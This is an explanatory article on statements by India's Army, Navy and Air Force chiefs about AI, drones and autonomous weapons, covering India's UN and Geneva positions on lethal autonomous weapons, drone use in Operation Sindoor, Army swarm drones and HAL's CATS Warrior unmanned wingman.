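# What Indian Army, Navy and Air Force chiefs have said about AI, drones and autonomy

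## The service chiefs' role and India's position on autonomous weapons

The Chief of the Army Staff, the Chief of the Naval Staff and the Chief of the Air Staff are the serving officers who head India's three armed services. Since 2020 these chiefs have often spoken at annual press conferences, parades and seminars about artificial intelligence (AI), drones (aircraft, boats or vehicles with no one aboard) and how much a machine should do without a person directing it. All three posts changed hands in 2026. General Dhiraj Seth now heads the Army, Admiral Krishna Swaminathan the Navy and Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit the Air Force. The chiefs' statements are very influential within their services, but a chief cannot approve a major weapons purchase alone, order a state company to build anything, or bind India to an international rule.

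### What a chief decides

The government appoints each chief for three years or until the age of 62, whichever comes first. The chief decides how the service's units organise and train, what doctrine they follow and how they use their existing equipment. For new equipment, the chief's headquarters writes the technical requirement, ranks it against the service's other needs and runs the trials.

The defence ministry decides what the services buy. Its Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister chairs and on which the chiefs sit, grants an "acceptance of necessity", a formal finding that the service needs the item. Tendering, trials and price negotiations follow, often for years, and the largest contracts go to a cabinet committee under the prime minister. Emergency powers provide a shortcut that matters for drones. The ministry granted them after the 2020 clashes with China in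 Ladakh, and again after the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, letting the services themselves sign contracts worth up to 300 crore (3 billion) rupees each.

The service chiefs also do not control design and manufacture. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) is the defence ministry's research arm. Hindustan Aeronautics Limited, the state-owned aircraft maker, is developing the CATS Warrior, an "unmanned wingman", which is a drone built to fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. A chief can press these bodies or complain about them, but they answer to the ministry. The government also has a policy of self-reliance (*Aatmanirbharta*), which calls for India to design and make its own defence equipment. A chief's praise for an Indian-made drone therefore partly reflects government policy, and to that extent it is weak evidence about the drone itself.

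The Chief of Defence Staff advises the defence minister on matters involving more than one service, chairs the chiefs' joint committee and runs the ministry's Department of Military Affairs. The post dates from January 2020. Its holder is not a service chief and, under the government's original terms for the post, has no command over the three service chiefs. General Bipin Rawat held it first, until he died in a helicopter crash in December 2021. General Anil Chauhan followed in September 2022 and General N.S. Raja Subramani in 2026.

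| Army | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| M.M. Naravane, December 2019 – April 2022 | Karambir Singh, May 2019 – November 2021 | R.K.S. Bhadauria, September 2019 – September 2021 |
| Manoj Pande, April 2022 – June 2024 | R. Hari Kumar, November 2021 – April 2024 | V.R. Chaudhari, September 2021 – September 2024 |
| Upendra Dwivedi, June 2024 – 2026 | Dinesh K. Tripathi, April 2024 – 2026 | A.P. Singh, September 2024 – 2026 |
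| Dhiraj Seth, since 2026 | Krishna Swaminathan, since 2026 | Ashutosh Dixit, since 2026 |

A chief's speech is weak evidence of a service's intentions because nobody has to act on it. It shows what the chief wants an audience to hear, though it is sometimes the first notice of a real change. Doctrine, a service's official published statement of how it intends to fight, takes longer to produce and usually outlasts the chief who signs it. But doctrine is also general, and the Navy can include unmanned vessels in its doctrine without ordering any.

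Equipment plans vary in how firm they are. The ministry publishes long-range lists of what the forces expect to need, mainly so that industry can prepare, but these commit no money. An acceptance of necessity starts a purchase that may still fail. Only a signed contract fixes a quantity and a delivery schedule. Demonstrations fit none of these categories well. The Army's 2021 demonstration of a drone swarm (a group of drones that adjust to one another's behaviour while pursuing a shared task) showed that the equipment worked that day, but not that units had it.

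### Which weapons choose their own targets

Speeches often use "drone" and "autonomous weapon" as if they meant the same thing. Suppose an enemy radar truck is behind a ridge, and an army has three ways to attack it.

In the first, a pilot at a distant console flies a drone over the ridge, sees the truck on a screen and fires. The drone is uncrewed, but a person makes every decision that matters. In the second, a crew launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. The crew has loaded a route and the truck's coordinates, and the munition flies there and dives without further instruction. It has autonomy in navigation, meaning that it navigates without a person directing each step. It does not choose its target, so it hits bare ground if the truck has driven off.

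In the third, the crew gives the weapon an area to search and a description, such as "air-defence radar". The weapon attacks anything it finds there that matches, so nobody has chosen this particular truck. If a second radar, perhaps one at a civilian airport, also fits the description, whether it is attacked depends on the weapon's sensors and on how carefully the crew drew the search area.

Diplomats call the third case a lethal autonomous weapon system. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by IDSA, a think tank that the defence ministry funds, defines the term as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets with little or no intervention by an operator. Some human control, meaning a person's power to approve, supervise or stop a weapon's use of force, can remain if someone watches the search and can call it off. Israel Aerospace Industries designed one such weapon,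 the Harpy loitering munition, decades ago. It is designed to find radars by their emissions and strike them without an operator approving the attack after launch. India is among the buyers.

### India's case against a treaty

Diplomats, not service chiefs, state India's position on autonomous weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2016 its members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, while the group was developing the eleven guiding principles that members adopted in 2019. The group works by consensus, so any member, including India, can block a result. Campaigners for a ban complain that states developing these weapons have used this rule to stall.

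India's first argument is that the existing laws of war are enough. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) explain the reasoning in *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India. Humanitarian law regulates weapons by their effects, whatever technology they use. For example, armies use lasers freely, but one of the convention's protocols prohibits lasers that blind. On this view, autonomy is a function, and rules should address its harmful uses.

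The comparison with blinding weapons only partly supports India's position. Blinding is an effect that can be identified in advance, whereas much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns the machine's decisions, namely whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it cannot. India replies that people remain responsible in every case. This addresses who is to blame more than whether the weapon should have been searching for targets unsupervised.

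India has also called a binding treaty premature because states had not agreed on what it would regulate. Bharadwaj and Bhatt recount that Indian diplomats pointed to the convention on international terrorism that India proposed in 1996, which had still not been adopted for lack of a definition of terrorism. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) repeated that India could support a "politically binding instrument" based on the guiding principles, meaning a public commitment without the force of law. Ray added that emerging technologies might improve compliance with the laws of war, and that stigmatising them would hurt developing countries.

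The official statements mention national security only briefly, referring to the "differing security realities" of member states. IDSA is more direct, saying that India regards two nuclear-armed neighbours, Pakistan and China, as hostile, and that China is investing heavily in what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. IDSA also relates the autonomous weapons debate to India's record on earlier treaties. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear test ban because it thought them unequal, and out of the landmine ban because of its border with Pakistan, but it joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which bind everyone alike. If that reading is right, India would want to know that China was bound, as well as a better definition, before it joined a treaty on autonomous weapons.

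### From voting no to voting yes

In December 2023, India was one of four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on autonomous weapons; 152 voted in favour. According to Bharadwaj and Bhatt, India's stated objection was that the resolution would duplicate the work in Geneva.

A year later India abstained. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 161 in favour and 3 against, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty. In its explanation of vote, India (2024) again objected to "parallel mandates and processes". It also voted against two passages in the preamble, one because it brought in human rights law and international criminal law, and the other because it referred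 to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement".

In November 2025 India voted for the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). But India (2025) abstained on the passage about human rights law and repeated that the Geneva convention was the proper forum. It also thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, and its yes vote reflected changes to the text at least as much as a change in its own position. India did not accept a binding treaty in its explanation of the vote.

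India's position is firmest on human responsibility. According to NDTV, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026 that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement must persist throughout an AI system's life. Singh also wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to respect "operational realities", and offered India's own framework for trustworthy AI in defence as a model. IDSA says the framework is DRDO's and describes it as a way to assess risk in military AI projects, covering matters such as reliability, security and transparency. None of this commits India to having a person approve each strike, since a commander who sends out the radar-hunting weapon in the third example remains accountable for it without ever seeing the truck.

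### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a report, which many observers had doubted it could do. The report contains a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. The group did not decide whether these should become law. India's ambassador welcomed the report the following week, at a meeting to prepare the convention's review conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the ambassador singled out the first agreed "working characterization" of the weapons and the "two-tier approach" of prohibiting systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest.

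That agreement weakened one of India's older arguments, because states now had at least a working description of what they might regulate. India still did not ask for treaty negotiations. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript of the session on autonomous weapons, its ambassador asked the review conference to endorse the agreed elements and give the group enough time to "continue deliberations", partly so that states could compare how they apply the principles at home. The ambassador again warned against a parallel set of rules elsewhere. Austria took the opposite view in the same session, saying that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations. The United States, like India, wanted more time and exchanges of national practice.

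On 21 November the review conference agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant ("Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact", AFP in The New Indian Express, 2026). Their opposition weakened the agreement and left its legal force undecided ("Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks", CNA, 2026).

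No separate Indian response to the agreement appears to be on record as of early December 2026. India could have blocked the agreement under the consensus rule but did not. The outcome is close to what India asked for in September, because the work stays in Geneva and nobody has yet committed to a treaty. The two-year deadline for a text suits India less well, since it had asked for time.

### Drones in Operation Sindoor

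The chiefs' argument about drones became much more concrete in May 2025, when India fought Pakistan. On 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as militant bases. In the four days of fighting that followed, both sides used drones on a scale new to the two countries. Most of the figures on the fighting come from one side or the other.

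On 8 May India said it had attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan and put a system at Lahore out of action. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, which are Israeli-made loitering munitions, and raised its count to 77 the next day. It admitted one had got through near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and damaging equipment, but did not admit losing the system.

India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places along the border on the night of 8 May, and that early examination of the wreckage suggested they were Turkish Songar drones. Pakistan denied at the time that it had attacked. On 10 May, the day of the ceasefire, it began an operation that it acknowledged. Its military later claimed to have flown armed drones over Indian cities, including New Delhi, but India has not confirmed this.

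The extent of the harm done by Pakistani drones is also disputed. Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, said in July 2025 that those used on 10 May had damaged no Indian military or civil infrastructure. His claim covers only that day and does not address casualties. On the evening of 9 May, a drone attack in Ferozepur, in Indian Punjab, burned three members of a family, one of whom died. The public accounts establish very little about the drones' autonomy. The Songar is remotely piloted, and the Harop can work with an operator who approves or aborts the strike, so neither side's drone count shows how many, if any, chose their own targets.

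Chauhan concluded that India could not win today's wars with outdated weapons and that reliance on imported technology weakened its readiness. The following month he said that India's planned national air-defence shield would need AI to handle the mass of incoming data. Outlook India (2026) reported in November that Subramani, the new Chief of Defence Staff, saw three shifts in modern warfare: the rising price of missile defence against cheap drones, competition driven by AI, and battlefields that extend across whole countries.

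## The Army: from the 2021 drone swarm to control over technology

The Army first flew an armed drone swarm in public on 15 January 2021, at its Army Day parade in Delhi, when General M.M. Naravane was chief. By the time General Dhiraj Seth took over in July 2026, the Army had put drones into its ordinary infantry battalions, and its leaders worried less about getting the technology than about controlling the software, chips and supplies behind it. Four chiefs have argued for AI and drones over this period, but they have said much less about how much autonomy weapons should have.

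### The Army Day demonstration

The drones attacked mock-ups of tanks, fuel depots and a terrorist hideout on either side of the parade ground. Smruti D, in *Flying SWARMS*, describes "mother" drones flying in low and releasing "child" drones, which carried out simulated suicide attacks one after another. Scout drones had investigated the targets first, according to Keller (2021) in *India demonstrates swarm of small unmanned aircraft able to locate targets*. The Week reported that other drones delivered first aid and dropped supplies by parachute. The defence ministry's press release, which DRDO (2021) reprinted, put the number of drones at 75. The Logical Indian's *Army Day Parade* mentions only "over 15", but most other accounts use the ministry's figure.

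A ministry spokesperson, A. Bharat Bhushan Babu, tweeted that the swarm could go 50 km into enemy territory and destroy targets, and the parade's presenter gave the same distance. Quwa's *India Demonstrates Drone Swarming Capability* put the range at 100 km. A parade ground is far too small to test either figure. Small multirotor drones like these usually fly for less than an hour, and at 60 km/h a 50 km trip takes fifty minutes one way. Mother drones might carry the smaller ones most of the distance, but nobody demonstrated that in Delhi.

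Babu also wrote that each drone was "autonomous and independent to carry out missions". Intelligent Aerospace (2021), following a report by David Hambling in Forbes, attributed the claim of autonomy to the event's commentary and said the swarm's exact capabilities were unclear. The presenter also said the operators could stay safely hidden, so people were involved in some way, though perhaps only to launch and watch the drones.

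The doubt matters because drones form a swarm only if they adjust to one another in flight. The targets in Delhi were mock-ups in known positions, and drones following preloaded routes would have looked much the same to spectators. A better test would have been to move a target during the flight, or remove ten drones and see whether the others took over their tasks. None of these accounts describes such a test.

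Official statements were open about the Army's move toward autonomous weapons. The project marked the beginning of the Army's "tryst with autonomy in weapon platforms", according to The Tribune. The ministry's statement, quoted by Janes, said the Army was "investing heavily" in "autonomous weapon systems", among other things. In the same period, India's diplomats were arguing that a treaty on such weapons was premature.

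### What the Army bought

The Army's partner in the demonstration was NewSpace Research and Technologies, a Bangalore company founded in 2017. Janes reported that NewSpace was developing its swarm technology under a February 2020 agreement with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited, which also wants air-launched swarms. The Army and NewSpace hoped eventually to fly up to 1,000 drones at once.

A trial at Secunderabad in August 2021 provided better evidence of autonomy than the parade had. *KICKING UP A SWARM* (Unnithan, 2021) describes quadcopters that flew for 15 minutes, scanning the ground, until they found a lone T-55 tank. They matched its camera image against an onboard library of targets and dropped their payload on it. This is close to the weapon that searches for a radar truck by description. But one tank in an open field is an easy case compared with a tank beside a bulldozer or a tank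 whose crew is surrendering. The description of the flight also leaves unclear whether an operator had to approve the drop.

The Army ordered swarm drones the same year. Grant Thornton's *Swarm drones* reports that it placed a 200 crore (2 billion) rupee order with Indian start-ups under a fast-track procedure, for a system that could carry out surveillance, electronic warfare and attacks, and that it selected NewSpace for the contract. In August 2022 the Army announced that swarm drones were entering its mechanised forces, and NewSpace began deliveries early in 2023. The demonstration therefore led to equipment in units within about two years, which is quick for Indian defence procurement, but to far fewer drones than the talk of 1,000-strong swarms implied.

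### Naravane's case for AI

In 2021 Naravane also called AI the "holy grail" of technology and described autonomous weapons as force multipliers, meaning that they let a force of a given size achieve more. That February he pointed to recent wars in Syria and between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where drones had done great damage to tanks, artillery and dug-in infantry, the arms on which the Indian Army had spent most of its money.

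China was the immediate reason for urgency. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in Ladakh in June 2020, and shortly before the parade Naravane told reporters that China and Pakistan together posed a potent threat. On the northern border, however, the Army needed surveillance before it needed drone swarms. SP's Land Forces, a military magazine, reported that work there in these years included building housing for more than 22,000 additional troops and getting drone and satellite images to units at short notice.

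The Army also set up an AI centre at its telecommunications college in Mhow, in central India. At the end of 2021 the defence ministry credited the centre with more than 140 deployments in forward areas. It did not explain what counted as a deployment, and the term would presumably cover a camera that detects movement at a fence as well as a weapon.

Naravane's most practical complaint was that the procurement rules were unsuited to digital technology. Tendering and trials take years. A howitzer will still be useful after that long, but a drone's software and radio links may be out of date before the trials finish. Emergency powers avoided these delays for small orders but left the ordinary procedure in place.

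He left the human role open. A swarm that asks permission before each attack multiplies a force, and so does one that does not.

### Pande and technology absorption

General Manoj Pande, Naravane's successor, argued that conventional force ratios had lost much of their meaning and that the light and small were prevailing over the large and heavy. He was giving a lecture in memory of General K. Sundarji, an Army chief of the 1980s who had foreseen a digital battlefield. ThePrint's *Conventional military force no more deciding factor, says Army chief* reports that Pande also expected no country to share its most advanced technology with India. He warned that a country that imports such technology risks remaining one technological cycle behind.

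In that lecture Pande said "we have swarm drones, loiter munitions and new artillery platforms", and listed a mounted gun and a towed gun among the artillery. The Army had ordered swarm drones. But ThePrint's *On first day as Army Chief, General Dhiraj Seth lays out his VIJAY priorities* (2026) reported that the major procurement decisions on mounted guns and advanced towed guns were still pending in July 2026. A chief who says "we have" can evidently mean that the Army has started a programme.

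Pande declared 2024 the Army's "year of technology absorption", meaning that it would bring new technology into units, training and tactics as well as buy it. His plans included adding drones and counter-drone equipment to infantry, artillery and armoured units, and raising new cyber units. The Army also drew up an AI roadmap, with 2026–27 as its target for bringing AI and data analysis into operations. It later extended the technology absorption theme through 2025.

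Opening a seminar on the theme on 24 April 2024, Pande called technology "the new strategic arena of competition", according to UNI, an Indian news agency. That month he also cautioned against treating technology as the sole driver of success, a useful correction to his own programme that fits the idea of absorption better than a list of inventions does. The seminar's published record, CLAWS's *YOTA Seminar Report 2024* (2025), also includes the argument that war now demands a whole-of-nation effort in which private companies have a significant part.

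The results are difficult to measure. Pande had spoken of 45 "niche" technologies with military uses and 120 Indian projects to develop and absorb them, but these figures count what the Army has started. The Army has not published better measures, such as the share of battalions that can find and hit a target with their own drones, or how long a unit needs to replace the drones it loses. When Seth took over, two and a half years after the theme began, ThePrint reported an expectation within the Army that he would make drones, AI and counter-drone systems "integral to the force, rather than niche capabilities". This suggests that much of the absorption was still to come.

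The Army chose to spread drones across ordinary units, but some outsiders disagreed. A day after Pande set out his plans in January 2024, a press digest from DRDO (2024) included a Financial Express article calling for a specialised corps for military drones. A separate corps would concentrate trained operators and repair crews, and could keep track of who is flying where. Under the Army's approach, a battalion commander can use drones at once, without asking a distant headquarters for them.

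### Dwivedi and drones in every unit

General Upendra Dwivedi, who became chief in June 2024, spoke of soldiers sharing space with robots. In January 2025, the Army's parade at Pune included four-legged robots designed to carry loads. The larger changes came after Operation Sindoor. On 26 July 2025, at the annual commemoration of the 1999 Kargil war, Dwivedi announced that infantry battalions now had drone platoons and that new artillery units would operate drones and loitering munitions.

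The Army named the infantry's drone platoons Ashni. Its head of infantry, Lieutenant General Ajay Kumar, said that October that there were 380 of them, one for each infantry battalion. The Army also planned 25 Bhairav battalions, light units of about 250 soldiers that carry out fast raids and also use drones. ThePrint likewise reported that the Army had sped up its purchases of drones and loitering munitions and reorganised units under new names, particularly after Operation Sindoor.

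This is the clearest case in the Army of a chief's words leading to organisational change. But it is weak evidence of autonomy, because a platoon can be very effective with drones that a soldier steers by watching a screen, and most of the small drones in Ukraine have worked that way.

Dwivedi came closer to discussing autonomy when he talked about speed. Commenting on a new data server at Jaisalmer, near the Pakistani border, he called for "decisions at the edge with smart kill-chain execution", as Aviation Defence Universe's *Indian Army on a march towards the Digital Battlefield* reports. The "edge" means computers close to the fighting, and the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Dwivedi wanted this because battles can become isolated, so a unit may have to fight after losing its link to headquarters.

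The risk of losing communications is a good reason to put computers near the front. But losing contact also makes human control harder, because it cuts off the senior officer who might have stopped an attack. Dwivedi's phrase covers software that only sorts sensor reports for a company commander, which raises few problems. It also covers software that ranks targets and leaves the commander ten seconds to object, which raises more problems even though a person formally approves each strike.

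At a conference in Delhi on 12 November 2025, General Dwivedi said the Army was looking at "human-centric technology" and called for the use of AI, robotics and cyber tools in "grey zones", meaning hostile activity short of open war (News On AIR's *Army Chief General Upendra Dwivedi Calls for Technology Democratisation and Citizen Engagement* (2025)). His other remarks suggest that by "human-centric" he meant equipment that suits the soldier, rather than a promise of human control. In the Jaisalmer comments, he wanted more than 1.2 million soldiers to wear wrist sensors that would track their health, location and readiness.

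Dwivedi still considered land central to victory. He told a management convention in September 2025 that "land will remain the currency of victory", according to RNA Media's *Army Chief Gen Dwivedi Stresses Land Dominance, Tech Upgradation, And Self-Reliance*. He usually spoke of China as part of a "two-and-a-half-front" challenge, along with Pakistan and insurgency at home. In a June 2026 interview with Rana (2026), *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*, his priorities included real-time surveillance from many kinds of sensor, long-range precision weapons and advanced artillery. On his last day in office, he called self-reliance a "core requirement" of national security and future warfare.

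### Seth and the new doctrine

Seth set out his priorities on 1 July 2026, his first day as chief, under the acronym VIJAY, the Hindi word for victory. The letters stand for vigilance, innovation and transformation, jointness and integration, *Atmanirbharta* (self-reliance) and *Yodha* (warrior) First. Rana (2026), in *New Army chief General Seth’s ‘VIJAY’ plan bets on tech, jointness and self-reliance*, took the plan as a sign of continuity with the reforms that followed Operation Sindoor, though it is general enough to fit almost any earlier policy. Seth's career is a better guide to his priorities, since he had spent much of it at Army headquarters planning what equipment the Army would need. He also inherited long delays in armoured vehicles, artillery and sniper rifles.

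At a defence summit held by the broadcaster NDTV on 27 September, Seth said technology was shortening battles but not necessarily wars, which now continued through long pauses. He said victory would still depend on territory, and the test of any new capability was how it helped the soldier on the ground. By this standard, a swarm that destroys twenty tanks has achieved something only if troops can then take or hold the land. Seth was speaking about the soldier's role in occupying ground, and did not address whether a soldier must also approve a drone's target.

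*Land victory only tangible factor in war, says Army chief* (IANS, 2026) reports that he also warned against "indigenous obsolescence", meaning that India might develop its own equipment only to find it out of date on arrival. Naravane had made the same complaint about procurement five years earlier, but this time it was aimed at Indian products. The warning is also a fair criticism of how the government measures self-reliance. Official figures show that the value of India's defence production almost quadrupled between 2014–15 and 2025–26, but that total includes outdated drones as well as good ones.

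The Army can get around slow procurement by doing more of the work itself. In October, Seth reviewed work on drones and 3D printing at an Army workshop in Bengaluru, according to webindia123's *COAS General Dhiraj Seth reviews indigenous defence technologies at Army Base Workshop* (2026). A workshop can change a drone's frame or battery in days, but it cannot make the drone's chips.

That month the Army also replaced its Land Warfare Doctrine. The previous edition, from 2018, when General Bipin Rawat was chief, treated AI as one of several emerging technologies to adopt and set no rules for autonomous weapons. Naravane, Pande and Dwivedi therefore made all their arguments under a doctrine written before the 2021 swarm demonstration.

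Defence Minister Rajnath Singh released the new edition of the Land Warfare Doctrine on 23 October 2026, at the end of a three-day conference of Army commanders that Seth chaired (Daily Pioneer, *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference*, 2026). Officials called it an "overarching framework" for preparing the Army for future conflicts (IANS, *Army Commanders' Conference begins; Rajnath Singh to release 'Land Warfare Doctrine'*, 2026). In *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine*, Rana (2026) linked it to the growing role of drones and precision strikes. Drones, already part of the Army's battalions, now also inform its doctrine. The official description does not cover what a weapon may do once it loses contact with its operator, which is the most important question for autonomy.

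### Technological swaraj

In early December Seth presented six points for what he called "technological SWARAJ". *Swaraj* means self-rule and was a slogan of India's independence movement. Amar Ujala's Hindi report *सेना प्रमुख का बड़ा संदेश* (2026) describes technological swaraj as national control over software, data, chips, satellites and the supply chain. According to its headline, Seth predicted that future wars will be fought over technology.

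This goes further than the older idea of self-reliance. A drone may count as Indian because a company in Bengaluru assembled it, even though its flight controller, radio and camera come from abroad. The foreign supplier can then stop selling parts, or leave a weakness in the software that an enemy can use. The Army had already run into this problem in February 2025, when the defence ministry cancelled contracts for 400 supply drones, many of them meant for the Chinese border, because of concerns about Chinese components.

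SWARAJ would also help with one part of human control. An army that can read and change its drones' software can check how they recognise targets and make sure that an order to abort works. With a foreign system whose software it can't inspect, it has to rely on the maker's assurances about both. But this control belongs to the country and its engineers. A fully Indian swarm could still search an area and attack whatever matches its library of targets, with no soldier approving the strike.

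## The Air Force: unmanned wingmen and drones as an extension of air power

The Air Force had been flying drones for 25 years when most of the Army's infantry got its own in 2025. Air Force chiefs have mostly described drones as one more kind of aircraft. The service's most ambitious unmanned project is the Combat Air Teaming System (CATS), in which a fighter would lead several drones into battle. Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) unveiled CATS in February 2021. Its main drone, the CATS Warrior, had not flown by April 2026, and the latest target for its first flight is 2027.

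### How CATS would work

HAL first showed the family as mock-ups at an air show in Bangalore. Parakala's *Aero India 2021* describes a crewed Tejas, India's light fighter, as the "mother ship", with the Warrior flying alongside or ahead of it. The other two systems HAL displayed, Hunter and ALFA (Air-Launched Flexible Asset), are smaller.

If a Tejas has to attack an airfield behind a belt of air-defence missiles, the Warrior can fly ahead and send back what its radar and infrared camera detect. The Tejas can then stay farther from the missiles and keep its own radar off, which makes it harder to find. H.V. Thakur, a HAL test pilot, called the Warrior a "sensor amplifier". It is too big for a fighter to carry, so it takes off from a runway under its own software and joins the Tejas in the air.

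The pilot, or a second crew member in a two-seat Tejas, then gives the Warrior a task, such as jamming a radar or bombing the runway, and the software works out the headings, speeds and turns. HAL's early plans had one fighter directing two to four Warriors from as far as 150 km away. The Warriors need a good deal of autonomy in navigation because nobody can steer that many aircraft by hand while flying another.

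HAL's public statements do not make clear who decides to fire. The company called the Warrior autonomous in 2021, but its chairman, D.K. Sunil, told the Indian Express in April 2026 that the drones would be "remotely piloted", in an interview that appears in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026). Both descriptions could be true if software flies the aircraft and a person approves each shot.

The smaller CATS systems include Hunter and ALFA. Hunter resembles a cruise missile, but it drops its weapon and returns to land by parachute. ALFA is a carrier that glides for about 100 km and then releases loitering munitions weighing about 25 kg each. Quwa mentions a plan for a Jaguar strike aircraft to carry 24 of these munitions. In HAL's concept, they would recognise radars, missile launchers and parked aircraft, and divide the targets among themselves. They are the part of CATS with the least human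 control, because a pilot who has released 24 munitions can't study the camera picture from each one.

All of this depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. iHLS's *India Developing Light Combat Aircraft Teamed with Unmanned Systems* reports that the Tejas had no operational data link when HAL unveiled CATS, and that HAL was testing an Indian one on a jet trainer. By mid-2025 HAL was checking the link with the Warrior, Sunil told FlightGlobal.

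If the link fails, the Warrior could fly home using inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. That is the safest choice, but an enemy could then send every wingman home by jamming the links. The Warrior could also circle and wait for the link to return, which would make it an easy target. Or it could carry on with its last task, and might bomb something that has changed since the pilot last saw it. HAL's descriptions of the Warrior cover its sensors and weapons in some detail but don't specify which of these it would do.

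### The Warrior's published figures

| Feature | Figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 2.1 tonnes | Early 2025 |
| Weight of the new prototype | 3 tonnes, with 5- and 7-tonne versions to follow | April 2026 |
| Engines | Two HAL turbojets, each with about 380 kg of thrust | January 2025 |
| Range | About 350 km out and back, or 700–800 km one way | February 2021 |
| Weapons | Two air-to-air missiles outside, anti-airfield bombs inside | February 2021 |

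The range figures are for an earlier design than the one HAL is now building and may not apply to it. The one-way figure applies only if the Warrior crashes into its target, which would make it a very expensive loitering munition.

The two turbojets together produce about 760 kg of thrust. That is over a third of the weight of a 2.1-tonne aircraft, a quarter of the weight of a 3-tonne one, and only about a ninth of the weight of a 7-tonne one. The larger versions will almost certainly need other engines, and India has struggled for decades to build jet engines for combat aircraft.

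### From mock-up to prototype

HAL began work on CATS in 2018 and approved about 390 crore (3.9 billion) rupees of its own money for the Warrior. At the unveiling, Defense Update reported that the first prototypes would fly within three to five years. Kadidal (2022) reported that the Warrior was in wind-tunnel tests in March 2022 and on schedule to fly by 2024.

The Warrior did not fly in 2024. Janes' *HAL loyal wingman aircraft conducts first engine ground test* reports that HAL first ran the engines of a full-scale demonstrator on the ground in Bangalore on 11 January 2025. A month later, Livefist (2025) expected a first flight that year. By mid-2025, Sunil had told FlightGlobal that HAL would spend 2026 on aerodynamics and flight-control software and fly the aircraft in 2027. In November, Business Today (2025) reported that the chairman had confirmed the Warrior would be ready in 2026.

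"Ready" probably meant a finished prototype rather than a usable weapon. Indian Masterminds' *HAL CATS Warrior Prototype Set for 2026 Reveal* (2026) reports that HAL will show a flight-capable prototype in 2026 and fly it the next year, which fits the 2027 date. In April 2026 Sunil said that HAL had finished the detailed design of the 3-tonne prototype and was making its parts and fuselage. The aircraft that ran its engines in January 2025 therefore seems to have been a step towards the one that will fly. The first flight has slipped by about three years since the 2022 forecast, which is not unusual for a new combat aircraft. Indian pilots have therefore not yet flown with the unmanned wingmen that speeches have described for five years.

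The Air Force supports the Warrior but does not appear to have ordered it. Sunil still called it self-funded in April 2026, and Alpha Defense's *HAL CATS Warrior* mentions only a potential Air Force requirement for up to 100. Self-funding lets HAL start without waiting for the ministry, but it also leaves the Air Force free not to buy the aircraft.

DRDO has long been working on another, larger stealth drone, widely known as Ghatak, which is separate from the Warrior. Ghatak is a tailless flying wing that would carry out strikes without a fighter beside it, and its designer, shape and job all differ from the Warrior's. DRDO flew a small test aircraft for Ghatak in July 2022, and that flight is sometimes mistaken for progress on unmanned wingmen.

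### Bhadauria, Chaudhari and the 2022 doctrine

R.K.S. Bhadauria was chief when HAL unveiled CATS, and V.R. Chaudhari succeeded him in September 2021. Both treated unmanned wingmen, swarms and AI as additions to crewed aircraft. Since 2018 the Air Force had been running a competition, named Mehar Baba, for drone swarms designed for disaster relief rather than attack. In June 2021 two small drones dropped explosives on the Air Force station at Jammu. After that the service also had to consider how to stop cheap drones.

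Chaudhari's most important contribution was a new "weapon systems" branch for officers, which he announced on Air Force Day in October 2022. It was the first new operational branch since independence. One of its four streams is for operators of remotely piloted aircraft, and the others are for two kinds of missile unit and for weapons operators in aircraft with more than one crew member. This gave drone operators their own career path, but within the Air Force and in the same branch as missile crews.

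The Air Force's 2022 doctrine, made public in early 2023, takes the same approach. It treats unmanned aircraft as one means of exercising "aerospace" power, a term that widens air power to include space. Like the Army's 2018 doctrine, it predates Operation Sindoor.

### Singh and the separate drone force

A.P. Singh gave the fullest argument for this approach on 3 October 2026, at his press conference before Air Force Day, when reporters asked whether India needed a separate drone force. According to IANS's *Drones not revolutionary but evolutionary for IAF* (2026), he replied that the Air Force had possessed these capabilities for decades, so drones were "evolutionary" for it rather than revolutionary. He agreed that loitering munitions helped create chaos and take down some of an adversary's forces, and said that the Air Force was acquiring more drones and more types of them. But he argued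 that drones have their effect together with other weapons, and that a force can't operate one type of weapon here and another somewhere else. He said the Air Force already had some specialised drone units and could form more, but had "not at all" considered a separate force.

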